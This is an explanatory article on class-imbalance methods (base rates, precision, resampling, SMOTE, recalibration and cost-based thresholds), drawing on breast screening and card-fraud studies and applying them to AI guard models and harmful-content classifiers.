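# Class-imbalance methods from epidemiology and fraud screening, applied to rare harmful content in AI data

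## Why is rare harm hard to detect, in patients, payments and AI conversations?

Class imbalance occurs when a program that sorts cases into categories, called a classifier, must find a category that makes up only a small share of the cases. Most women who attend breast screening do not have cancer, most card payments are legitimate, and most of what people type to a chatbot breaks no rule. Epidemiologists and fraud analysts worked on this problem long before AI developers, who now borrow their methods to find harmful content. Harmful content here means user requests, model responses or training documents that a safety policy forbids.

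Rare harm is hard to detect for two reasons. A program that learns from examples has few examples of the harm to learn from. Even if it learns well, it then has to check so many harmless cases that a small error rate on them can produce more false alarms than there are real cases.

### A mammogram, a payment and a chat

The MASAI trial in Sweden compared ordinary breast screening, with two readings of each mammogram, against screening in which an AI system assigned each examination one or two readings and highlighted suspicious findings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in the AI-supported arm screened 53,043 women, called back 1,110 and found 338 cancers. A positive here is a woman with breast cancer, and all other women are negatives. The label is the recorded answer against which researchers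 train or judge a detector. For women who were called back, it comes from the further examination. For everyone else, the researchers had to wait to see whether a cancer appeared. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same trial, counts the cancers that came to light between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported arm, or about 82. Some of these may have grown after the screen, but the researchers counted them all as misses.

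For payments, *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) uses a public set of 284,807 European card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. A positive is a payment made by someone other than the rightful cardholder. Berlin trained a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of a payment's features into a score, on part of the data. On transactions held back from training, the model caught 83% of the frauds and flagged 0.1% of the honest payments. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (Lucas and Jurgovsky, 2020) explains that human investigators label payments after consulting the cardholder. A fraud that nobody notices therefore presumably stays in the data as an honest payment.

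The counterpart in AI is a guard model, a classifier that labels another AI model's prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-tier guard that scans all conversations. A fast classifier picks out content related to biological and chemical risks or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then checks whether a response is in a forbidden category, and blocks it if the risk is high. On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the high-risk cybersecurity cases.

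In AI conversations, a positive is an exchange that the policy forbids, and the label is somebody's interpretation of that exchange. Nothing can confirm it in the way that a biopsy confirms a cancer or a cardholder confirms a fraud. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, which describes OpenAI's earlier moderation system, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that no clear and widely agreed categorisation of undesired content exists. Their scheme counts "I will kill you" as violence, though the same words may be unobjectionable in fiction, and it exempts hate speech that is quoted for comment.

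AI developers use such labels to filter training text, train guard models and monitor live use. Similar classifiers can be used for all three. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a convening on openness in AI, notes that a classifier which cannot recognise some kind of content in production will not recognise it in the development pipeline either.

### Rates that sound alike

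Five rates describe how a detector performs on a population, and the MASAI figures provide all five. The "detector" here is the radiologists and the AI system together. Gommers and colleagues report the recall and a specificity of 98.5%, and the other rates come from dividing the trial's counts.

| Term | Meaning | AI-supported arm of MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | share of all cases that are truly positive | 0.79% |
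| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | share of true positives that the detector flags | 80.5% |
| False positive rate (one minus specificity) | share of true negatives that the detector flags | 1.5% |
| Precision (in medicine, positive predictive value) | share of flagged cases that are truly positive | 30% |
| Flag rate | share of all cases flagged, rightly or wrongly | 2.1% |

A screening test that wrongly flags only 1.5% of healthy women is still wrong about seven in ten of the women it flags, even when it works as intended. Healthy women are so numerous that 1.5% of them is 772 people, compared with 338 women whose cancer the screening found.

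The word "recall" can mislead machine-learning readers of mammography papers. Radiologists use it for calling a woman back, and the eleven guidelines that *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* reviewed all recommend tracking the "recall rate", the proportion of mammograms that readers send for repeat or further assessment. This is the flag rate, whereas recall in machine learning is the share of actual cancers that screening detects. A reader who confused the two would think screening detected 2.1% of cancers when it detected 80.5%.

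Flag rates and false positive rates are also easy to confuse, and when harm is rare the two can be nearly equal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a guard for Anthropic's models flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of production traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of queries. A low flag rate also limits how much harm a guard can catch. If 0.1% of queries were harmful, a guard that flagged 0.05% of all queries would miss at least half of the harmful ones.

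Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector classifies correctly, is close to useless when harm is rare. A fraud model that never flagged anything would correctly classify about 99.8% of the transactions in Berlin's data. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when auditing their human annotators. Agreement with the auditors could be arbitrarily high because nearly every example was harmless, so they instead audited samples with many likely harmful examples.

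Most detectors give each case a score and flag those that score above a threshold. Discrimination is how well the scores rank positives above negatives. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. About one in five of the cases that a calibrated model scores at 0.2 should turn out positive. A model can have either property without the other. For example, dividing all of a calibrated model's scores by ten would preserve the ranking but make every probability wrong. *TRUST* (2026), a paper on breast cancer screening, warns that strong discrimination does not guarantee calibration, and that modern neural networks are often overconfident.

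### A million exchanges

Bayes' formula connects precision to the other rates:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The top line is the share of all cases that are correct alarms. The bottom line adds the share that are false alarms, so it equals the flag rate.

Suppose a guard model scans a million exchanges, of which 0.1% are harmful, with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Reviewers must then check 10,940 flagged exchanges, of which 950 are harmful, a precision of about 9%.

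If the developers cut the false positive rate to 0.05% and keep the recall, the false alarms fall to about 500 and precision rises to about 66%. If the guard instead keeps its original recall and 1% false positive rate, but 10% of exchanges are harmful, it catches 95,000 of 100,000 harmful exchanges and raises 9,000 false alarms among the 900,000 harmless ones, for a precision of about 91%. Most of the unchanged guard's flags are therefore correct on this traffic, although most were wrong when harm was rarer.

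Equivalently, the odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of harm before screening, multiplied by recall and divided by the false positive rate. With 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the multiplier is 95, which raises odds of 1 to 999 to only about 1 to 10.5. Perfect recall would raise the multiplier to 100 and precision to a little over 9%. Lowering the false positive rate can improve precision much more, because that rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, while recall can rise only from 95% to 100%.

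Neglecting this arithmetic is the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models foresee unethical actions by other models, guards against it by computing precision at a stated prevalence of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if its precision at that prevalence is at least 70% and it catches at least three quarters of the positives. This is better practice than reporting precision on a balanced test set, but the choice of 8% matters a great deal, because a monitor that just met the 70% bar would have a precision under 3% if the prevalence were 0.1%.

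Current guards may have false positive rates above the 1% in the example. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the smaller of its two open guard models wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless items on English benchmarks and misses 9.5% of harmful ones. At 0.1% prevalence, those rates would give a precision of about 2%. *Exstill* (2026), which compares its developer's own guards with four public ones, found that Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of harmless benchmark items and the other three public models flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Benchmarks probably contain more harmless items that look harmful than ordinary traffic does, so these rates may well be lower in use. But to reach the 66% case, the false positive rate would have to be about ninety times lower than HaloGuard's.

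Fraud detection shows that such rates are attainable, at least on that kind of data. Berlin's model, with 83% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, has a precision of about 59% at the dataset's own prevalence. If fraud were ten times rarer, only about one flag in eight would be correct. Berlin therefore defines a score's meaning by the false positive rate, which depends only on honest payments, rather than by precision. Statisticians have long made the same distinction. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) recounts that precision-based summary measures change with prevalence, while the ROC curve, a plot of recall against the false positive rate, does not. A good ROC curve therefore doesn't show whether the alarms are worth reviewing. Neither does recall alone, which is the only measure in the results table for OpenAI's two-tier guard.

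### Base rates and their units

Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the prompts that OpenAI sampled from live use in 2022, and hateful threats in 0.017%. At that rate, 10,000 randomly drawn prompts would contain about two hateful threats, and annotators would have to label nearly 600,000 to find a hundred. OpenAI therefore also searched for prompts that were likely to be harmful.

For a current estimate, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply, and used an automatic grader to label the results. The grader marked about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns as harassment. OpenAI cautions that these labels may lack precision for rare behaviours. A grader that wrongly marked one harmless turn in 10,000 would produce about 10 false positives per 100,000 turns, more than the total marked here.

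Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, used language models to look for extremist content in 200,000 random documents from Dolma, an open training corpus. Using the British government's definition of extremism, the two newer models they tried flagged 315 and 195 documents, and a further model confirmed 195 and 150 of these. They call their estimate a lower bound because nobody rechecked the documents that the models did not flag. But when Mattheis closely read thirty confirmed texts, ten for each of three definitions, only ten of the thirty were extremist, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the estimate.

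*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a much higher rate for its training corpus, where a safety classifier flagged 4.7% of documents as harmful. That figure includes false alarms. A stronger model re-examined 975 documents that the classifier had put in the most severe class, and it confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were safety data sheets, source code and domain-registration records. Datasets for training guard models can contain a higher share of harmful content than live traffic. In the one that *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses, 3.6% of the training pairs are harmful, but the traffic a chatbot receives may have a different rate.

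| Setting | What counts as positive | Counted per | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, MASAI | cancer found at screening or in follow-up | woman | 0.79% | Hernström and colleagues; Gommers and colleagues |
| European card payments | fraud | transaction | 0.172% | Berlin |
| OpenAI traffic, 2022 | self-harm; hateful threats | prompt | 0.04%; 0.017% | Markov and colleagues |
| ChatGPT, 2026 simulation | forbidden sexual content; mental-health responses; harassment | conversation turn | 0.07%; 0.02%; 0.0086% | OpenAI |
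| Dolma training corpus | extremist text, confirmed by a second model | document | 0.08% to 0.10% | Nikolaev and Mattheis |
| Guard-model training set | harmful exchange | prompt-response pair | 3.6% | *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* |
| Filtered training corpus | document scored harmful (a flag rate) | document | 4.7% | *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* |

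The rates in the table have different units, so a rate for breast cancer ninety times that for harassment by a chatbot does not mean that breast cancer is ninety times as common. Suppose 10,000 users each send a hundred messages in one week, and 1,000 of those million messages are harmful. The rate per message is 0.1%. If ten users wrote all the harmful messages, the rate per user is also 0.1%, but if a thousand users wrote one each, it is 10%. A longer window would raise the per-user rate again, as more people send their first harmful message. Converting one rate into another requires knowing how the harm clusters, so OpenAI's 2025 estimates of mental-health conversations give separate figures for weekly users and for messages.

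The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per test or per person. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* estimated how likely a woman is to get a false alarm over a decade of screening, using 2,969,055 examinations of 903,495 women. At MASAI's false-alarm rate of 1.5% per screen, a healthy woman would have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in ten screens, if the errors were independent. A chatbot user may send more messages in a week than a woman has mammograms in her life, so screening every message could produce false alarms for a larger share of users.

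### The standard remedies

*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) names three well-established responses to class imbalance. Resampling changes the class ratio of the training data by dropping examples of the common class, or by repeating or synthesising examples of the rare one. Cost-sensitive weighting makes some errors count more than others, so a missed fraud might count more than an unnecessary call to a cardholder. Moving the threshold changes only the score at which the trained model flags a case.

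## Does rebalancing the training data improve a detector?

In medicine and card fraud, rebalancing the training data usually doesn't improve a detector much. Balancing the classes raises the model's scores, so a fixed cut-off catches more positives. Lowering the cut-off on the original model has about the same effect and leaves its probabilities intact. But some kinds of model rank cases better after training on balanced data, and using only a sample of the common class can save a lot of work.

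### Dropping, repeating and interpolating

Suppose a training set contains 100,000 card payments, 100 of them fraudulent. Random undersampling keeps the fraudulent payments, draws 100 of the 99,900 legitimate ones at random and discards the rest, which leaves 200 cases. Random oversampling keeps every payment and redraws fraudulent ones, with replacement, until there are as many of them as legitimate payments. Each fraudulent payment then appears about a thousand times.

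SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new positives instead of copying existing ones. The program picks a fraud, chooses at random one of the frauds most similar to it (usually the nearest five), and places a synthetic fraud at a random point on the line between the two. For example, a quarter of the way from a fraud of €100 at 2:00 to one of €180 at 4:00 is a fraud of €120 at 2:30. The program repeats this until the classes balance. The method assumes that whatever lies between two positives is also positive, which can be false. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, warn that in clinical data it can produce patients who could not exist, for example by interpolating between categories or between laboratory values that constrain one another.

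Whichever method developers use, they should set the test data aside first and resample only the rest. If they oversample before splitting the data, copies of the same fraud case end up in both the training and test sets, which inflates the test score because the model has memorised those cases. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* cites an experiment in which a minimal neural network reached 99.9% recall on card fraud through deliberate data leakage.

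### What balancing does to a probability

Consider all the cases that have the same features, so that the model cannot tell them apart, and let p be the share of them that are positive. Now keep every positive but only a fraction b of the negatives, chosen at random. Positives still make up p of the original group, but the negatives shrink from 1 − p to b(1 − p). A model that learns the new data perfectly will therefore report the probability

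p_s = p ÷ [p + b(1 − p)]

In terms of odds, p/(1 − p) has become p/[b(1 − p)], so undersampling divides the odds by b. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = b·p_s ÷ (b·p_s + 1 − p_s)

*When Is Undersampling Effective in Unbalanced Classification Tasks?* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) describes this shift with fraud detection in mind. If 0.1% of cases are positive, balancing them to 50:50 means keeping one negative in 999. This multiplies every case's odds of being positive by 999.

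| True risk | Risk that the balanced model reports |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

A reviewer who sees a score of 91% will expect the case to be harmful, but 99 in 100 cases with that score are harmless. The usual cut-off of 0.5 now corresponds to a true risk of 0.1%, so the detector flags every case with above-average risk. Rebalancing raised every case's odds by the same factor, so the ranking of the cases is unchanged. Setting the original model's cut-off at 0.001 would have flagged the same cases.

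Random oversampling works the same way in principle. Repeating each positive m times multiplies the odds by m, which is the same as setting b to 1/m. SMOTE, however, changes where the positives lie as well as how many there are. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that, for this reason, the odds correction works for undersampling but not for SMOTE. The correction also requires that developers choose which negatives to drop without regard to their features. If they discard mainly the negatives that look easy, the odds shift by different amounts in different parts of the data, and no single b can correct them all.

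All this describes a perfect learner with unlimited data. Real models learn from finite samples, so balancing might still help them find patterns they would otherwise miss. Clinical researchers have tested this most thoroughly.

### Clinical tests

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, used records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for an ovarian or nearby tumour. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to four-fifths of the data, with three predictors such as age and the tumour's diameter, and tested them on the rest. They measured discrimination by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80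 whether they left the training data alone or used any of the three methods.

At a cut-off of 0.5, the original model caught 31% of the malignant tumours and cleared 96% of the benign ones, while the balanced models caught roughly 70% and cleared about three quarters. But when the researchers lowered the original model's cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, it performed about as well as the balanced models.

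The balanced models were also worse for deciding whom to treat. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues calculated net benefit, which counts the patients a model rightly sends for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it sends needlessly. For doctors who would act only on a risk of 30% or more, the balanced models had a negative net benefit, which is worse than treating nobody. The researchers then simulated 24 kinds of dataset, 2,000 times each, with between 1% and 30% positives. The median AUC with the original data was at least as high as with balanced data in every scenario.

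Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, reached the same view using mathematics, simulations and data from the International Stroke Trial. They proposed a "plug-in" correction that converts a balanced model's output back to a risk in the original population. Models with this correction were generally better calibrated than those without it and discriminated equally well. There seems to be little reason to balance the data if the balancing has to be undone to get a usable probability and doesn't improve the ranking.

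Logistic regression is a simple model, however, and other models may benefit more from rebalancing. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms, including two that undersample internally. They trained each on the original data, on data balanced by each of the three methods, and on data balanced by a variant of SMOTE that afterwards deletes cases whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class. Across 18 simulated scenarios, the uncorrected models were always calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones. The effect on discrimination varied. When 2% of cases were positive, balancing improved how well cases were ranked by support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between classes, and by random forests, which average many decision trees. XGBoost, which adds up small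 trees that each correct the errors of the last, ranked cases less well after balancing.

In the same paper, Carriero and colleagues predicted deaths within 90 days among 34,098 intensive-care patients, of whom about 17% died. Every model with an imbalance correction overestimated the risk of death. Balancing the data worsened discrimination for all the algorithms except the support vector machine, which improved slightly.

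Andersen and colleagues ran the broadest test on real patients. They retrained published and new risk models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis deaths and low blood sugar. The share of positive cases ranged from 1.9% to 34.9%. They balanced the training data to 1:1 and left the test data unchanged. Compared with the original models, the typical AUC changed by −0.002 after random oversampling, −0.004 after undersampling (which may be due to chance) and −0.01 after SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, worsened, rising by between 0.029 and 0.080.

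How bad that is depends on the prevalence. In the data on undiagnosed diabetes, 4% of people were positive, so predicting a 4% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.038. XGBoost scored 0.027 when trained on the original data and 0.184 after undersampling. Its AUC was 0.83 both times, so the undersampled model ranked people just as well as before, but its probabilities were much worse than giving everyone the same 4%.

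Most of this damage comes from the odds shift. Clinical researchers report a calibration intercept, the amount one must add to a model's log-odds to make its average predicted risk match the observed outcome rate. Converting these intercepts from log-odds to odds gives the factor by which the balanced models overstated the odds. According to the formula, that factor should equal the number of negatives per positive.

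| Data | Negatives per positive | Factor by which balanced models overstated the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 4.2 | 3.7 to 4.5 |
| Simulated patients, 10% positive (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 9 | at least 8 |
| Simulated patients, 1% positive (van den Goorbergh and colleagues) | 99 | at least 90 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost (Andersen and colleagues) | 24 | 31 after undersampling, 26 after oversampling, 6 after SMOTE |

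The agreement is close except for SMOTE, but it does not always hold. AutoGluon, a tool that combines several models, overstated the odds only about fourfold after random oversampling of the same diabetes data. A flexible model can probably isolate the repeated cases so narrowly that the copies hardly affect other people's scores.

### Can recalibration repair the damage?

Recalibration means fitting a second, small model that converts scores into better probabilities. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues shifted all the log-odds by one constant, which corrected the average risk in nearly all their simulations. Carriero and colleagues used the same kind of shift, which corrected the average risk but couldn't change how widely the predictions spread. Oversampling and SMOTE had often made the predictions too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a constant shift doesn't fix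 that. So Carriero and colleagues' finding that recalibration does not always work applies to this simple version.

More flexible methods can do better. Liu compared Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, with isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls. On five public datasets, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.052 for models trained on the original data and 0.061 after SMOTE. Platt scaling reduced the SMOTE gap to 0.021, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.025. Liu did not recalibrate the original models in that comparison, so it doesn't follow that SMOTE with recalibration beats recalibration alone. SMOTE also raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, but it fell to 0.848 after Platt scaling, partly because the calibration step used up 30% of the training data.

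*Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* cautions that Platt scaling, though popular for this purpose, has limitations. One difficulty is that the fitted curve has the wrong shape if an analyst fits it to raw probabilities instead of log-odds. Undersampling adds a constant to the log-odds, so a straight-line adjustment on that scale can reverse it exactly. Developers who know what fraction of the negatives they kept can apply the exact correction without extra data to estimate it.

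### Card fraud and the moved threshold

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues were more open to undersampling than the clinical researchers. In their analysis, undersampling shifts the model's probabilities and also makes the model less stable, because fewer cases remain to learn from. Whether it produces a better detector depends on the sample size, the variance of the classifier and the degree of imbalance. This is reasonable, but it gives a developer little help in predicting the result before trying it.

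*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* tested SMOTE on the public card-fraud data that Berlin also used, and measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. The best detector was the simplest, a random forest trained on the original data with a cut-off of 0.5, which scored 0.861. Adding SMOTE and choosing the best cut-off on validation data lowered its F1 to 0.838. Logistic regression's F1 fell by 9.2 points.

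By contrast, SMOTE improved gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost. Its F1 rose from 0.589 to 0.842 and its AUC from 0.791 to 0.972, so the ranking itself had improved. But the original F1 was well below the 0.721 of a plain logistic regression, so SMOTE may have helped only because the original model had failed to fit. Even with SMOTE, gradient boosting did not match the random forest trained without it. SMOTE also raised the gradient boosting scores so much that the best cut-off was 0.984, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged far too much.

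The study's second part covers 45 tasks and concludes that SMOTE generally helps. SMOTE with a tuned cut-off raised F1 by an average of 0.076 over an untouched model with a cut-off of 0.5. But tuning the cut-off alone raised F1 by 0.059, so SMOTE accounted for at most a small part of the gain.

| Model | Gain in F1 from tuning the cut-off | Gain in F1 from SMOTE and tuning the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
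| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Random forest | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Small neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |
| Average | +0.059 | +0.076 |

For three of the four model types, adding SMOTE gave worse results than tuning the cut-off alone. SMOTE's average advantage comes entirely from the fourth, a small neural network. Thirty of the 45 tasks are synthetic and ten more come from a single set of handwritten digits, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

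Many published gains from resampling probably arise because the model trained on the original data was judged at a cut-off of 0.5. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations with 1% positives, the typical such model caught no positives at that cut-off, because hardly any predicted risks reach 50% when the average is 1%. Almost any change that raises the scores will look like a large improvement by comparison. A fair test tunes each model's cut-off on validation data, or uses a measure such as AUC that doesn't depend on a cut-off.

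### When balancing does change the ranking

Moving the threshold can't explain every reported benefit of resampling. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)* (2023) describes models that predict which urology patients will have an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Resampling significantly raised AUC and precision for most of the algorithms. AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, and precision from 0.35 to 0.86. The models also overestimated the number of positives, but the researchers argue they can still be useful when doctors only need to separate high-risk from low-risk patients.

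That argument is sound if the ranking really improved. The size of the gain is hard to reconcile with the results from Andersen and colleagues' ten datasets, where the largest improvement in AUC was from 0.88 to 0.91. Any study with gains like these should be checked for resampled cases in the test data, since such leakage raises AUC as well as recall. Selective publication may also help explain the gains. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, the protocol for a review of studies from 2009 to 2024, includes tests for publication bias and for the influence of small studies.

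The case for resampling is better supported for weak models. *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* (2022) compares balancing methods on simple classifiers and on three leading gradient-boosting programs. Balancing could improve the weak classifiers but not the strong ones, which did better without balancing than the weak ones did with it. On metrics based on yes-or-no decisions, strong models did about as well with a tuned cut-off as with balancing. For these models, random oversampling was also as effective as the more elaborate SMOTE-like methods. A developer who finds that SMOTE helps may therefore do better to switch to a stronger model.

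The type of model should matter because the class ratio can change how a decision tree ranks cases, but not how a correctly specified logistic regression does. In the regression, the ratio affects only the intercept, and the coefficients that determine the ranking stay the same. A tree chooses its splits by how well they separate the classes in the training data, so a different ratio can lead to different splits. Andersen and colleagues suggest this as the reason for their one clear gain, in which a random forest predicted low blood sugar from 3.7 million intensive-care readings. Even there, the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to whether the top-scoring cases are truly positive, fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the undersampled model may have been worse for someone who can review only the top few cases.

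The neural network in the 45-task study had a stopping rule that may have ended training before it learned much about the rare class. Guard models are also neural networks, but they are far larger and have already learned from a great deal of text. The smaller network's gain from SMOTE is therefore weak evidence about them, and direct tests on harmful content are a better guide.

### Sampling to save work

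Epidemiologists change the class ratio for a different reason. To study a rare disease, they usually find people who already have it, choose a random sample of people who do not, and compare the two groups, rather than follow a whole population and wait for cases. This is called a case-control study, and undersampling applies much the same design to existing data.

King and Zeng (2001) brought the method to political science in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. Their example dataset has 303,814 records, one for each pair of countries in each year, and only 1,042 of these are for pairs at war. Measuring a new variable for every record would be very expensive, and most pairs, such as Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, have so little to do with each other that data on them is almost no use for studying the causes of war. King and Zeng advise collecting all the wars and a small random sample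 of the peaceful pairs, which can save up to 99% of the non-fixed costs of data collection.

To recover true probabilities, the analyst corrects the intercept of the logistic regression. If τ is the share of positives in the population and y their share in the sample, then

corrected intercept = estimated intercept − ln{[(1 − τ) ÷ τ] × [y ÷ (1 − y)]}

With τ at 0.1% and a balanced sample, the analyst subtracts ln 999, or about 6.9. This is Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' correction on a logarithmic scale. King and Zeng note that epidemiologists usually credit the correction to a paper by Prentice and Pyke, published in 1979, 36 years before the fraud researchers published theirs. King and Zeng also describe an alternative, weighting each sampled case so that the sample matches the population. Weighting is more robust if the model has the wrong form, though slightly less efficient if the form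 is right.

The design works because each additional negative improves the estimate less than the one before. In the simplest comparison of two groups, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/positives + 1/negatives. With 100 positives, using 100 negatives gives twice the variance that unlimited negatives would, and using 500 gives only 1.2 times. King and Zeng therefore advise using all available negatives if they are free, but say it is seldom worth collecting more than about two to five per positive if they cost something to collect.

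This is a much better reason to undersample than the hope of a more accurate model, but it suggests a milder ratio than the usual 1:1. A developer with a million labelled exchanges, 1,000 of them harmful, could train on the harmful ones and 5,000 of the others, using well under 1% of the computation. But 5,000 harmless examples may not be enough. A large text model has far more to learn about harmless conversations than a regression with a few variables does about peaceful cases, and false alarms come from harmless conversations missing from its training data.

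The saving on labels is harder to transfer to AI conversations. King and Zeng's design assumes that somebody already has a list of the positives. Historians know which countries were at war, and hospitals and banks have lists of diagnosed patients and disputed payments, so the researcher saves the cost of measuring everything else. AI developers already have the text, but labelling it is expensive, and they can't select all the harmful exchanges until someone has labelled them.

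King and Zeng also warn against selecting the two groups in different ways. If a researcher takes liver-cancer patients from a hospital and healthy people from the general population, the groups differ in how readily they seek medical care as well as in whether they have cancer. Similarly, if a guard model's harmful examples come from professional testers and its harmless ones from ordinary users, the model might learn to recognise the testers' style. Correcting the intercept would not help, because the model would have learned to use the wrong features.

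### Few positives, or a low share of them

A dataset of a million exchanges with 1,000 harmful ones has the same class ratio as a dataset of 10,000 with ten harmful ones. The first may well be adequate for training a detector, but ten harmful examples would be too few no matter how many harmless exchanges the dataset contained.

King and Zeng's work on small samples helps to separate the two problems. Logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events, and for a simple model with one predictor, whose effect is known, they approximate the error in the intercept as

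(π − 0.5) ÷ [nπ(1 − π)]

where n is the number of cases and π the average probability of a positive. When π is small, this is very nearly −1 divided by twice the number of positives. With ten positives the estimated odds are about 5% too low, and it makes almost no difference whether those ten are among 1,000 cases or 100,000. With a thousand positives the error is 0.05%. The size of the bias depends on how many positives there are, and hardly at all on how rare they are.

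King and Zeng also provide a correction for this bias, separate from the one for sampling. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression*, a set of lecture notes, reports later findings that the bias correction overshoots somewhat in samples of fewer than 200. The notes recommend penalised likelihood instead, a way of fitting the model that stays nearly unbiased with very few positives and always yields an estimate. Balancing the training data to fix this bias would make the error much larger. At 0.1% prevalence, the odds would go from 5% too low to 999 times too high.

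When positives are few, undersampling adds to the problem by reducing the negatives to the same small number. In one of van den Goorbergh and colleagues' scenarios, it left an average of 25 positives and 25 negatives to fit a model with 24 predictors, and ordinary logistic regression often failed to reach a solution. Liu found a similar problem in a dataset with 34 positives and about 70 negatives for each positive. Undersampling left about 50 training cases, and the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small sample, because a control model with equally few cases did just as badly. But the control's training data were also balanced, so its odds had shifted too. That shift alone could explain the result, since a model that learned nothing from balanced data and gave every case a probability of 50% would have a gap of about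 0.49 here.

Oversampling avoids discarding data, but a thousand copies of ten harmful exchanges contain no more information than the original ten. SMOTE creates new examples only by interpolating between existing ones. If all ten exchanges concern weapons, neither method will teach the detector anything about fraud. To cover fraud, developers need new positives, which they can search for in real traffic or have a language model write.

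## How should the costs of misses and false alarms enter the model?

A bank loses far more by missing a €2,000 fraud than by checking an honest payment, and balancing the classes doesn't account for that difference. If a model's probabilities are calibrated, the costs of its errors need to be included only once, in the probability threshold for flagging a case. Also weighting the training by those costs usually makes the decisions worse. Estimating the costs is harder than applying them. Fraud analysts can estimate much of the cost from the payment itself, but AI developers mostly have to guess.

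### Elkan's rule

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive. Let cFP be the cost of a false alarm and cFN the cost of a miss. Flagging the case is a mistake if it is negative, so flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) × cFP. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × cFN. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p) × cFP is less than p × cFN, which rearranges to

p > cFP ÷ (cFP + cFN)

Elkan (2001) derives this rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and points out that only the ratio of the costs affects the decision. With equal costs, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. Among cases just above that cut-off, about 1,000 are harmless for every harmful one. This ratio follows from the stated costs and does not by itself mean the detector is broken.

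The simple rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If correct decisions do have costs, cFP becomes the cost of flagging a negative minus the cost of leaving it alone, and cFN becomes the cost of missing a positive minus the cost of flagging it.

Elkan warns against measuring these costs from different baselines. The cost table for a well-known German dataset of loan applicants assigns the bank a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for turning away a good customer, and nothing otherwise. The 5 is money lost, but the 1 is profit forgone, and the table omits the profit from a good loan. The cut-off for refusing a loan, a one-in-six chance of default, is still correct because it depends only on the differences between costs. But total costs can be wrong. A bank with four customers, one for each combination of lending decision and repayment outcome, ends up 8 units poorer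 than a bank with four customers who all borrow and repay, but the table puts the gap at 6. The gap is wrong because the two banks have different shares of defaulters, so a table like this can't be used to compare total costs between populations with different prevalence.

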